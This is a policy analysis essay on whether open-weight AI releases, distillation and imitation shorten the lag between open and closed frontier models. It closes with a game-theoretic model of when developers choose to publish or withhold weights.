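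DeepSeek's R1 was a much better source of training data for other models, because it wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering and anyone could read them. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems, and filtered out those with wrong answers. It then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, using only these samples and no reinforcement learning.

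DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using mathematics, coding and science problems. The percentage scores below are for this model and one of the same size that learned from R1's solutions.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
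|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distilling R1 beat reinforcement learning on every test and used far less computing. This is some of the most direct evidence that a released model can save others work, since the comparison excludes the work of making R1, which people who download it don't have to repeat. But this was only one comparison at one model size, and a longer or better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap.

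The distilled model also scored below its teacher, which got 79.8 percent on the AIME test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that pushing past the current limits may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can quickly bring a developer who is well behind R1 close to its level, but a developer already at that level needs other methods to improve further.

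### Copying designs and methods

Publishing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, since nobody can run the weights without knowing how the layers fit together. Developers don't have to reveal how they trained the model, but many publish some of that too. Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua.

A published architecture spares others many failed experiments. Training a very large model is so expensive that developers are reluctant to try an untested architecture, and one that has already worked at full scale is much safer. But an architecture contains no knowledge, so whoever copies one still has to find the data, chips and engineers, and pretrain the model from random weights.

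Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, built on a released model with its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling is an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for any given token. It is a mixture of experts, which means each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This design largely follows DeepSeek V3, the model underlying R1, according to the company's technical description as reported by Wu. *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026) cites this borrowing as a big reason the company moved so fast.

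Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling itself, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It then fine-tuned the model on examples written by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports. But according to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, this was only the first stage of post-training, and most of the computing after that went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling drew on Chinese models for its layout and early fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines paid for most of the rest of its development.

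Inkling did not reach the frontier. In a passage quoted by Willison, Thinking Machines wrote that it was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", and recommended it as a base for customization. Inkling does show that a new company can produce a large, competitive model with the help of other companies' releases. It is unclear how much later Inkling would have appeared without that help. Murati's team included experienced people from OpenAI, who presumably already knew something about building large models.

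Designs can pass through several companies in this way. In its report on Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, Moonshot describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek V3's. To make Composer 2, Cursor then trained K2.5 with a modified version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024, and used DeepEP, free DeepSeek software that moves data between chips. Composer 2 therefore draws on DeepSeek's work in three ways, although its base model did not come from DeepSeek. Cursor has in turn published some of its low-level training code, which anyone, including DeepSeek, can use.

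Most of this reuse doesn't depend on open weights. If DeepSeek had kept V3's weights private but still published its architecture, GRPO and DeepEP, Moonshot and Cursor would have gotten much of the same benefit. A policy that stopped companies from publishing weights but not papers and code would therefore let most of this reuse continue. A company can also publish a model's weights and say almost nothing about how it trained them.

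### How much building goes on

Most of what is known about derivatives comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders can name the model they started from. Lambert and Brand (2026) used these labels in *The ATOM Report* to follow about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. Qwen models were the starting point for 1 percent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 percent by February 2026. Over the same period, Meta's share rose to 44 percent and then fell to 11 percent.

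These are shares, so they show which models people prefer to build on, not how much they build. Some of Qwen's gains came from Llama and from Mistral, a French developer whose models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. If Alibaba had published nothing, many of the same people would probably have kept building on Llama or Mistral. So for most derivatives, any single release matters less than whether someone keeps releasing decent models.

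People mostly download small models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and models with 7 to 9 billion made up a third. Download counts are a rough measure, because automated testing systems download small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of people. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, removed much of the automated traffic and found a similar pattern. They counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, including image and speech models. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of well-equipped users had moved to very large models, but the typical download was still small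 enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing layer of intermediaries that repackage large developers' models to run on cheaper hardware. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads of models less than a year old. Much of their work is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Quantization adds no new abilities and usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but it lets many more people run it.

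In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined the family trees of 1.86 million models. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantized copies, and only two of the eighteen had children of their own. They also found that the license changed in about 15 percent of the cases where one model descended from another, usually toward looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original ones. A developer that relies on its license to prevent dangerous uses of later versions therefore can't count on those conditions lasting long.

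The other study, by Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, comes closer to asking whether derivatives become starting points themselves. From 2.56 million model records, the researchers reconstructed a network that included about 270,000 adapters, 244,000 fine-tuned models, 125,000 quantized copies and 14,000 merges, which combine the weights of several models. They then scored each derivative that had both a parent and descendants, by looking at what other people built in the 90 days after it appeared:

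(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

*X* is the number of new models built on the derivative alone, *Z* the number built on its parent alone, and *Y* the number built on both. A score of 1 means everyone switched to the derivative, and −1 means everyone stayed with the parent. Across 29,286 derivatives, the average was −0.53, and the most common result was close to −1. People building a new model usually start from the large developer's original model rather than someone else's improvement of it.

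The score is somewhat unfair to derivatives. A good fine-tuned version of a very popular model competes with everything else built on that model, so it can attract dozens of followers and still score close to −1. Even so, there is little sign here that builders steadily improve on one another's derivatives; most start again from the new Qwen model when Alibaba releases one.

The family trees also leave out the links that matter most for catching up with the frontier. Wei and colleagues point out that Qwen3 doesn't appear as a descendant of Qwen2, because Alibaba trained it as a new base model. Inkling also started from its own pretraining, so a tree of inherited weights doesn't show what it drew from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 does inherit its weights from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor offers it as a service, so those weights aren't on Hugging Face. As a result, this method counts hundreds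 of thousands of mostly small derivatives but misses most of the few that come close to the frontier.

### Did LLaMA speed up research?

Downloads and family trees show that people use open models, but not that they do more research because of them. Researchers might have swapped an older model for LLaMA and carried on at the same pace. Habibi tried to find out by looking at activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

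The study compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 who had contributed to major software projects unrelated to AI. It excluded Meta employees. Habibi compared each person's weekly contributions with that person's average before LLaMA's release on February 24, 2023. The estimated effect is the change among the language model researchers minus the change in the comparison group. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as holidays.

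Activity among the language model researchers dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were busy trying out LLaMA, then climbed for several weeks before leveling off. Estimates of the increase range from 40 to 140 percent, depending on the method and time span. The gain was about 0.8 contributions per person per week. The percentages make the change sound larger than it was for most people, because going from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200 percent increase.

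The bigger problem is that ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and interest in language models had surged. That would have raised activity among language model researchers much more than among people working on unrelated software, with or without LLaMA. Their activity was already rising somewhat before the release. Habibi adjusted for this earlier trend in two ways and got similar results. Habibi also ran the analysis on only the days before GPT-4 came out on March 14, and found a smaller but still significant increase. These checks help, but they can't fully separate LLaMA's effect from that of a boom that was speeding up at the same time, and Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA. The study is also not a clean test of a restricted release, because LLaMA leaked about a week into the period.

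Even if LLaMA did cause much of the increase, it would still matter who did the extra work. When Habibi looked only at code added to public projects, the increase was significant among academics but not among researchers in industry. Industry researchers did become more active on GitHub overall, but that count also includes reviewing code, managing reported problems and proposing changes. A contribution can also be anything from a new training method to a corrected typo. The study is reasonable evidence that a release can get more people working on language models, but it doesn't measure how much closer any of them came to the frontier.

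### A higher floor and a faster chase

An open release can expand what people with modest means can do without helping anyone catch up with the leading developers. R1 greatly expanded what such people could do. According to Lambert and Brand, by May 2026 people had downloaded the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 24.7 million times, almost exactly as often as R1 itself. People who could not run R1 at home could run the distilled model on a good desktop computer. For the casual misusers in Commey's model, this spread matters more than anything happening at the frontier.

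A company trying to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic gains very little from downloading the same model. Its own models are already better than a distilled 32-billion-parameter one, and it can't learn how to pretrain a larger model from other people's adapters for small ones. Qwen's share of new derivatives could rise from 69 to 100 percent without speeding up progress at the frontier or among the developers just behind it.

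The better evidence for the loop comes from the few large models whose makers have said what they borrowed. Composer 2 and Inkling show that well-funded companies do start from other companies' releases, which they would be unlikely to do if it saved them nothing. But Composer 2 is strong mainly at programming, and Cursor has stopped building on Kimi for its next model. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing in total. An open model helped Cursor compete sooner, but the company expects to need its own pretraining to go further.

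Neither Cursor nor Thinking Machines has said how much time the Chinese releases saved it. If they saved a few weeks, the second link of the loop exists but is too weak to shorten the lag much. If they saved a year, a few such releases could speed up the whole field.

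## Whether open releases have shortened the lag

If published models save other developers a lot of time, open-weight models should be catching up with closed ones sooner than they used to. Most measurements now put the lag at three to ten months, depending on the test, and few show it getting steadily shorter.

### Measuring the lag

The usual method starts with the best open-weight model on a given day and its score on some test. The researcher then looks up the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high:

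lag = *t* − *C*(*s*)

where *s* is the best open-weight score on day *t*, and *C*(*s*) is the day a closed model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day every day and drops only when a better open-weight model comes out, so a figure taken on a release day understates the usual lag.

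These figures all measure how long ago closed models were at the level open-weight models have reached now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs the forward-looking gap, because the futility claim is about how soon someone will match that model. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so the length of its lead could only be forecast.

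The measured lag can change by months depending on what counts as catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, using its index of many benchmarks. Because the scores are noisy, it refitted the index on many random resamplings of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamplings. That rule is generous, and the average would be six months if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher.

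The stricter figure is probably more accurate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The choice of rule may also partly explain why Bengio and colleagues got a lag of about a year from the same index.

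The choice of test affects the measured lag at least as much. Developers can train a model on the kinds of questions that appear in public benchmarks, which may raise its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason. In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on a set of nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Some of that difference could come from how the models were run. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

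The lag also varies by skill and by the hardware people have. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. That second lag may be the one that matters for casual misusers, who can't run a trillion-parameter model at home.

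### Is the lag getting shorter?

Only a few researchers have measured the lag in a comparable way at different times. For hacking skills, the best comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into eras and timed how long open-weight models took to pass the first closed model of each era.

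| Measured by | What they measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average lag | 3 to 3.5 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Raschka | General ability, lag on release day | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AISI | Hacking skills | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from spring 2026) |
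| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass the first closed model of an era | 8.5 months (May 2025) | 4.8 months (April 2026) |

The rise in Epoch AI's average is too small to mean much. The earlier figure had a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch calculated it differently. Raschka's figures rise and then fall.

The tests also differ on when open models came closest. On Epoch's index, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. On the public and private benchmarks mentioned above, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. That growth fits poorly with the loop, because R1 was unusually useful for training other models, so one would expect lags to shrink in the months after its release.

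AISI's result fits the loop better. It gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

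AISI also warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 whose jumps in hacking ability were among the largest it had seen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed US models.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the model's successor, GLM-5.3, on a cyber index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. AISI used different tests, so Barry's figure of 6-7 months doesn't show that the gap widened again, but it gives no sign that it kept narrowing either.

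Cloutier and colleagues make the clearest case that the lag is shrinking. In their account, a leading laboratory discovers something and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview, and an updated version of R1 closed the initial gap 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. They find that the time taken to close the gap has roughly halved with each era.

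However, there have been only three eras, and where each one began is a matter of judgment. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Passing the first model of an era also doesn't mean catching the leader. The average time between releases from the leading laboratories fell from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 in the agent era, so the updated R1 was about two closed releases late and Kimi K2.6 was nearly three late.

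A single index can be badly misleading about the lag. The lag on the main Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and in June 2026 *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a linear trend to forecast that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin also averaged the lag over 18 separate benchmarks and found that it had stayed almost flat at just under five months, which undercut the forecast. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

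These figures don't fit the idea that every open release shortens the next lag. Developers published many models between 2023 and 2026, including several that others certainly built on, yet the best open-weight models are still several months behind. The lag may have fallen for some skills, such as hacking, without falling in general.

### What a steady lag can hide

The loop could still be operating even though the lag is steady, because closed models have been improving faster than before. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improved by 6 index points a year, and that the frontier has improved by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. If open-weight developers had continued at 6 points a year while the frontier improved by 14, the lag would have grown by nearly seven months every year. The lag stayed steady, so open-weight developers must have sped up about as much as the leaders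 did.

Open releases may have helped them do that, but so may cheaper computing, published research or distillation from closed models.

The difference in what open and closed models can do can also grow while the lag stays the same. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by the length of hacking task they could complete, measured in human working time. That length doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. With that lag, closed models can handle tasks 1.5 times as long at the slower pace and twice as long at the faster one, so withholding a model for the same few months now delays access to a larger gain in ability.

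Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that are more favorable to open models. Using data on task length from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, with doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted trend lines are weak support for that projection, especially since Mozilla also finds that the gap "resets every release cycle".

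All of these measurements start too late, because they date a capability from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had it for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model in December 2026, matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Counting from mid-February would make the lag 289 days.

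Unreleased models therefore make the true lag longer than the measured lag, but they don't necessarily change the trend. In these two examples, the wait between training and release got shorter, so measuring from the end of training would make open-weight developers appear to have sped up even more. This could reverse if leading companies start keeping their best models for internal use. The measured lag could then fall to zero while the true lag grows, because open-weight developers would be catching up only with the models the companies chose to sell.

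### The comparison nobody can observe

The loop works only if earlier releases made the lag shorter than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe what the lag would be in 2026 if Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had kept their weights private.

Suppose that in such a world a capability would first appear in a closed model in month *C* and in an open-weight model in month *O*. In the real world, earlier open releases brought the closed model forward by *c* months and the open one by *o* months. The lag that people measure is then

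(*O* − *C*) − (*o* − *c*)

Researchers can observe only the actual lag, not what it would have been without open releases. A lag of four months might mean that the releases had no effect, or that they shortened it from ten months.

Closed developers' advantage in computing power gives some reason to expect that the lag would have grown. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The difference in training compute between the best closed and open models has also grown, though not dramatically. Open-weight models still roughly kept pace, so perhaps something else offset the difference in compute.

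This is probably the best indirect argument that open releases shorten the lag, but it isn't strong. Epoch AI guesses that the difference in *total* computing budgets hasn't changed much, in which case there is less to explain. Even if something was shortening the lag, it could have been any of the routes by which knowledge gets out of the leading companies.

### Distillation from closed models

The most disputed of those routes is distillation from closed models. In July 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier, though it doesn't think distillation can bring them level. In its view, China has too few chips to build better models than the US, and distillation partly makes up for this because it takes much less computing than training from scratch.

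A steady lag of a few months is about what one would expect if followers were copying, since they can't start until the original is available. But other kinds of imitation would produce the same pattern. Anthropic also has an interest because it sells the models being copied, and it did not estimate what the lag would be without distillation.

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation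 as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

Reuters based its report partly on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. These are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but much weaker evidence of what made the strongest Chinese models strong. In a typical example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, but a project of that size doesn't explain how Moonshot built Kimi K3.

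The Shanghai project also shows why it is hard to separate distillation from open releases. The researchers trained an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, on answers from a closed model. If Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5-72B private, they would have needed another model to train. A developer that pretrains its own models can distill a closed model instead of building on open releases, but other developers will usually need an open-weight model to train on the closed model's answers.

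How much distillation helps is uncertain. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its method. Developers can plausibly collect enough text, since distilling R1 can take around 4 billion tokens and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. From evidence like this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. For example, if distillation makes computing power go three times as far, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power can compete as though it had three tenths.

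Claims about particular models have less evidence behind them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. GPT-5.5 had been out for only about two months when GLM-5.2 appeared, so Z.ai would have had to distill it quickly.

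Nathan Lambert, by contrast, argued in Interconnects that distillation from closed US models contributed relatively little, at most, to Kimi K3. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. This suggests Moonshot did a lot of its own work, since DeepSeek's distilled models all scored below the model they were distilled from, but a ranking can't establish how much distillation contributed.

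### Theft, hiring and imitation

Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up, but a company that then published them would give the victim evidence of the theft. Undetected theft might explain one surprising model, but it does not explain well why several developers have stayed only a few months behind for years.

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral. But researchers also move from smaller companies to the leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. If the leading companies attract more talent than they lose, hiring may lengthen the lag.

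Imitation is a better candidate. As with GPT-3, learning that something works, plus a few hints from papers or gossip, can be enough to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release, though OpenAI never published its weights. Both cases took about as long as today's lag, so imitation could perhaps produce a lag of this size without open weights.

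Open releases can shorten the lag only so much. A developer that understood a new method on the day it came out would still need months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other developers' methods.

Capabilities become public sooner when computing gets cheaper, as happened with GPT-2. The effect on the lag is less clear, because the leading companies buy the same chips, usually in larger numbers.

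### How to tell the causes apart

The closest thing to a natural experiment began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write complete, sophisticated software exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected the ability to spread eventually and wanted to give defenders a head start. Other developers couldn't buy access to the model, so distilling it would have been difficult. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such exploits.

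Z.ai's five-month lag behind Mythos Preview was about normal. If developers could catch up only by distilling the leading model, restricting access to Mythos Preview should have made the lag unusually long. But Z.ai could have distilled other models. OpenAI had been selling access since late April to GPT-5.5, which also made a large jump in AISI's tests, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Z.ai could also have built on its own GLM-5.2 or on other companies' open releases. The episode therefore suggests that a developer can roughly match a withheld capability within half a year without unrestricted access to the first model that had it, but it doesn't show which route Z.ai took.

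In December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three, by Raschka's count. Amazon could download Kimi K3 and read Moonshot's technical report as easily as any Chinese company, so access to open releases can't explain why Moonshot was ahead. American companies may be more reluctant to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, which would fit the distillation explanation. But Amazon may also have started later or had different priorities, and a comparison of two companies is weak evidence.

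A sudden halt to open releases would be more informative. Suppose the Chinese government told developers there to stop publishing weights, while chip supplies and access to closed models stayed the same. If the remaining open-weight developers fell further behind over the next year, they had probably been relying on the Chinese releases. If they kept pace, open releases have only a weak effect on the lag. The comparison would have to follow the same developers before and after the halt, because the overall lag would grow anyway once the best ones stopped publishing.

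The same reasoning applies to the other causes. If distillation shortens the lag, and OpenAI and Anthropic found an effective way to block bulk collection of their models' outputs, the lag should grow about a generation later, mainly among the developers that had depended on distillation. In November 2026 Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. Those limits may test how much computing power matters, but the US could crack down on distillation at the same time, and then nobody could tell which measure had lengthened the lag.

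Researchers could also compare the lag across skills. After January 2025, anyone could collect R1's worked solutions in mathematics and programming, but for many other skills no open-weight model produced comparably useful training data. If open releases shorten later lags, the lag should have fallen most in mathematics and programming, even after allowing for how fast closed models were improving at each skill.

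A more direct test would be to train three copies of one base model with the same computing budget. The first would learn only from its own attempts at problems, the second from an open-weight model's outputs, and the third from a closed model's. DeepSeek's comparison of direct reinforcement learning with distillation resembled the first two parts of this test, except that the budgets differed and DeepSeek owned the teacher. Comparing the second and third copies would show how much a closed teacher adds when a good open one is available. If it adds little, a crackdown on distillation from closed models would do little to lengthen the lag as long as others kept publishing strong models.

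Even that experiment would measure savings in computing, and converting those into months saved requires knowing how a developer would otherwise have spent its time. Developers have records that would help, such as which models generated their training examples and when each project began, but those accused of distillation have little reason to publish them.

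## When the expectation of release confirms itself

Developers deciding whether to publish a model have to guess what their rivals will do. If each publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true, even though all of them might have preferred to hold back. A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when this can happen.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that it considers somewhat dangerous. If it withholds the model and nobody else publishes an equivalent, the public gets the capability 12 months later than it otherwise would. If somebody else does publish one, withholding buys only 1 month. Withholding also costs the developer users, attention and goodwill, and it considers this cost as bad as losing 4 months of delay. Let *p* be the chance, as the developer sees it, that somebody else publishes. The expected delay in months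 is

12 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 12 − 11*p*

Withholding is worthwhile when the expected delay is more than 4 months, which happens when *p* is below 8/11, or about 0.73. A developer who estimates *p* at 0.6 expects 5.4 months of delay and withholds, while one who estimates it at 0.8 expects 3.2 months and publishes.

Suppose every developer is in this position. If all of them withhold and expect the others to keep withholding, each gets 12 months of delay, more than the 4 needed to make withholding worthwhile. If all of them publish and expect the others to do so, a developer that withheld would get only 1 month. Universal restraint and universal release are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that no developer can do better by changing course alone. Which one happens depends on what developers expect of each other. This passes Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the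 same developers with the same models would have done the opposite if they had expected something else.

More generally, let *D* be the delay bought if nobody else publishes, *d* the delay bought if somebody does, and *c* the cost of withholding, all in months. Withholding pays when

*p* < (*D* − *c*) / (*D* − *d*)

Beliefs matter only if *c* lies between *d* and *D*. If *c* is below *d*, withholding is the better choice even when a rival is certain to publish. Withholding is always better if the developer loses nothing by it, since 1 month of delay is better than none. So the futility claim can justify a release only if the developer also has something to lose by withholding.

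In the loop, earlier releases give others a better starting point, which shortens *D*. The table keeps the cost at 4 months and *d* at 1 month. The last column shows the results if each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of publishing.

| Delay if nobody else publishes | Withholding pays while *p* is below | Rivals needed to make publishing pay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.73 | 6 |
| 9 months | 0.63 | 5 |
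| 6 months | 0.40 | 3 |
| 5 months | 0.25 | 2 |
| 4 months | never pays | 0 |

When the delay falls from 12 months to 6, the developer that put the chance at 60 percent switches from withholding to publishing, though its view of its rivals hasn't changed. At 4 months, withholding loses if there is any chance that a rival will publish, and only breaks even when there is none. Below 4 months, release is the only stable outcome. The futility claim then becomes true, and it would stay true even if every developer stopped believing it.

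It therefore matters when developers change their minds. If they came to trust one another while the delay was still 12 months, they could move from universal release to universal restraint. They could no longer do so once enough releases had shortened the delay, because nobody can take back published weights.

It is hard to place the industry in this table. The measured lags range from three to ten months, so some are shorter than the invented 4-month figure and some are longer. They were also measured while several developers were publishing regularly, whereas *D* is the delay when no other developer publishes, which nobody has observed.

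### One rival too many

With five rivals, each with a 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. With six it is 0.74. The threshold for publishing is 0.73, so a sixth rival leads the developer to publish instead of withhold, even though each rival's chance of publishing is still 20 percent.

The rivals can do the same calculation. With seven developers, each faces six rivals and concludes that publishing is the better choice, so the true chance of a release is 1 rather than the forecast 0.74. With six, each faces five rivals and withholds, so the true chance is 0 rather than 0.67. The two forecasts were almost the same but led to opposite outcomes, and both were wrong when the developers made them.

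Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the rivals decide independently. Developers follow the same news and watch one another, so their decisions are probably correlated. In the extreme case, where either all of them publish or none do, the chance of a release stays at 20 percent however many rivals there are. A developer that treats its rivals' decisions as independent is therefore likely to overestimate *p*, and in this example that can be enough to start the releases.

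### Committed releasers

Now suppose one developer will publish its weights whatever the others do, but trails the leaders by 6 months. Somebody is then certain to publish an equivalent, but this is not a good enough reason for a leader to publish. As long as the other leaders hold back, withholding still delays the spread of the capability by 6 months, and what the leader gives up by withholding is worth only 4 months of delay.

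A committed releaser makes restraint more fragile. The most a leader can gain by withholding falls from 12 months to 6, so the threshold for the remaining rivals drops to 0.4. If the committed releaser trails by only 3 months, withholding is never worthwhile. Its distance from the frontier therefore matters more than its existence. If other developers' releases help it catch up, they can sustain the loop through this one company. If it depends heavily on those releases, restraint by the others would leave it further behind and make their restraint more worthwhile.

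A developer may have good reasons to publish regardless of what its rivals do. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats openness as a move in a race where only the winner matters. Each developer tries to maximize its own progress minus that of its strongest rival. If it opens its model, it gains from outside contributions, reputation and recruitment, but its rivals also learn from the model. It should open the model when it would gain more than its strongest rival.

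Suppose a leader has 100 points of progress and a follower has 80. Either would gain 5 points by opening its model. The follower would gain 10 points from learning from the leader's model, while the leader would gain only 2 from the follower's. The follower should therefore open its model, which would narrow the gap from 20 points to 17, but the leader should keep its model closed because opening it would narrow the gap to 15. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that a developer that is far enough behind can gain from openness even if all the others stay closed.

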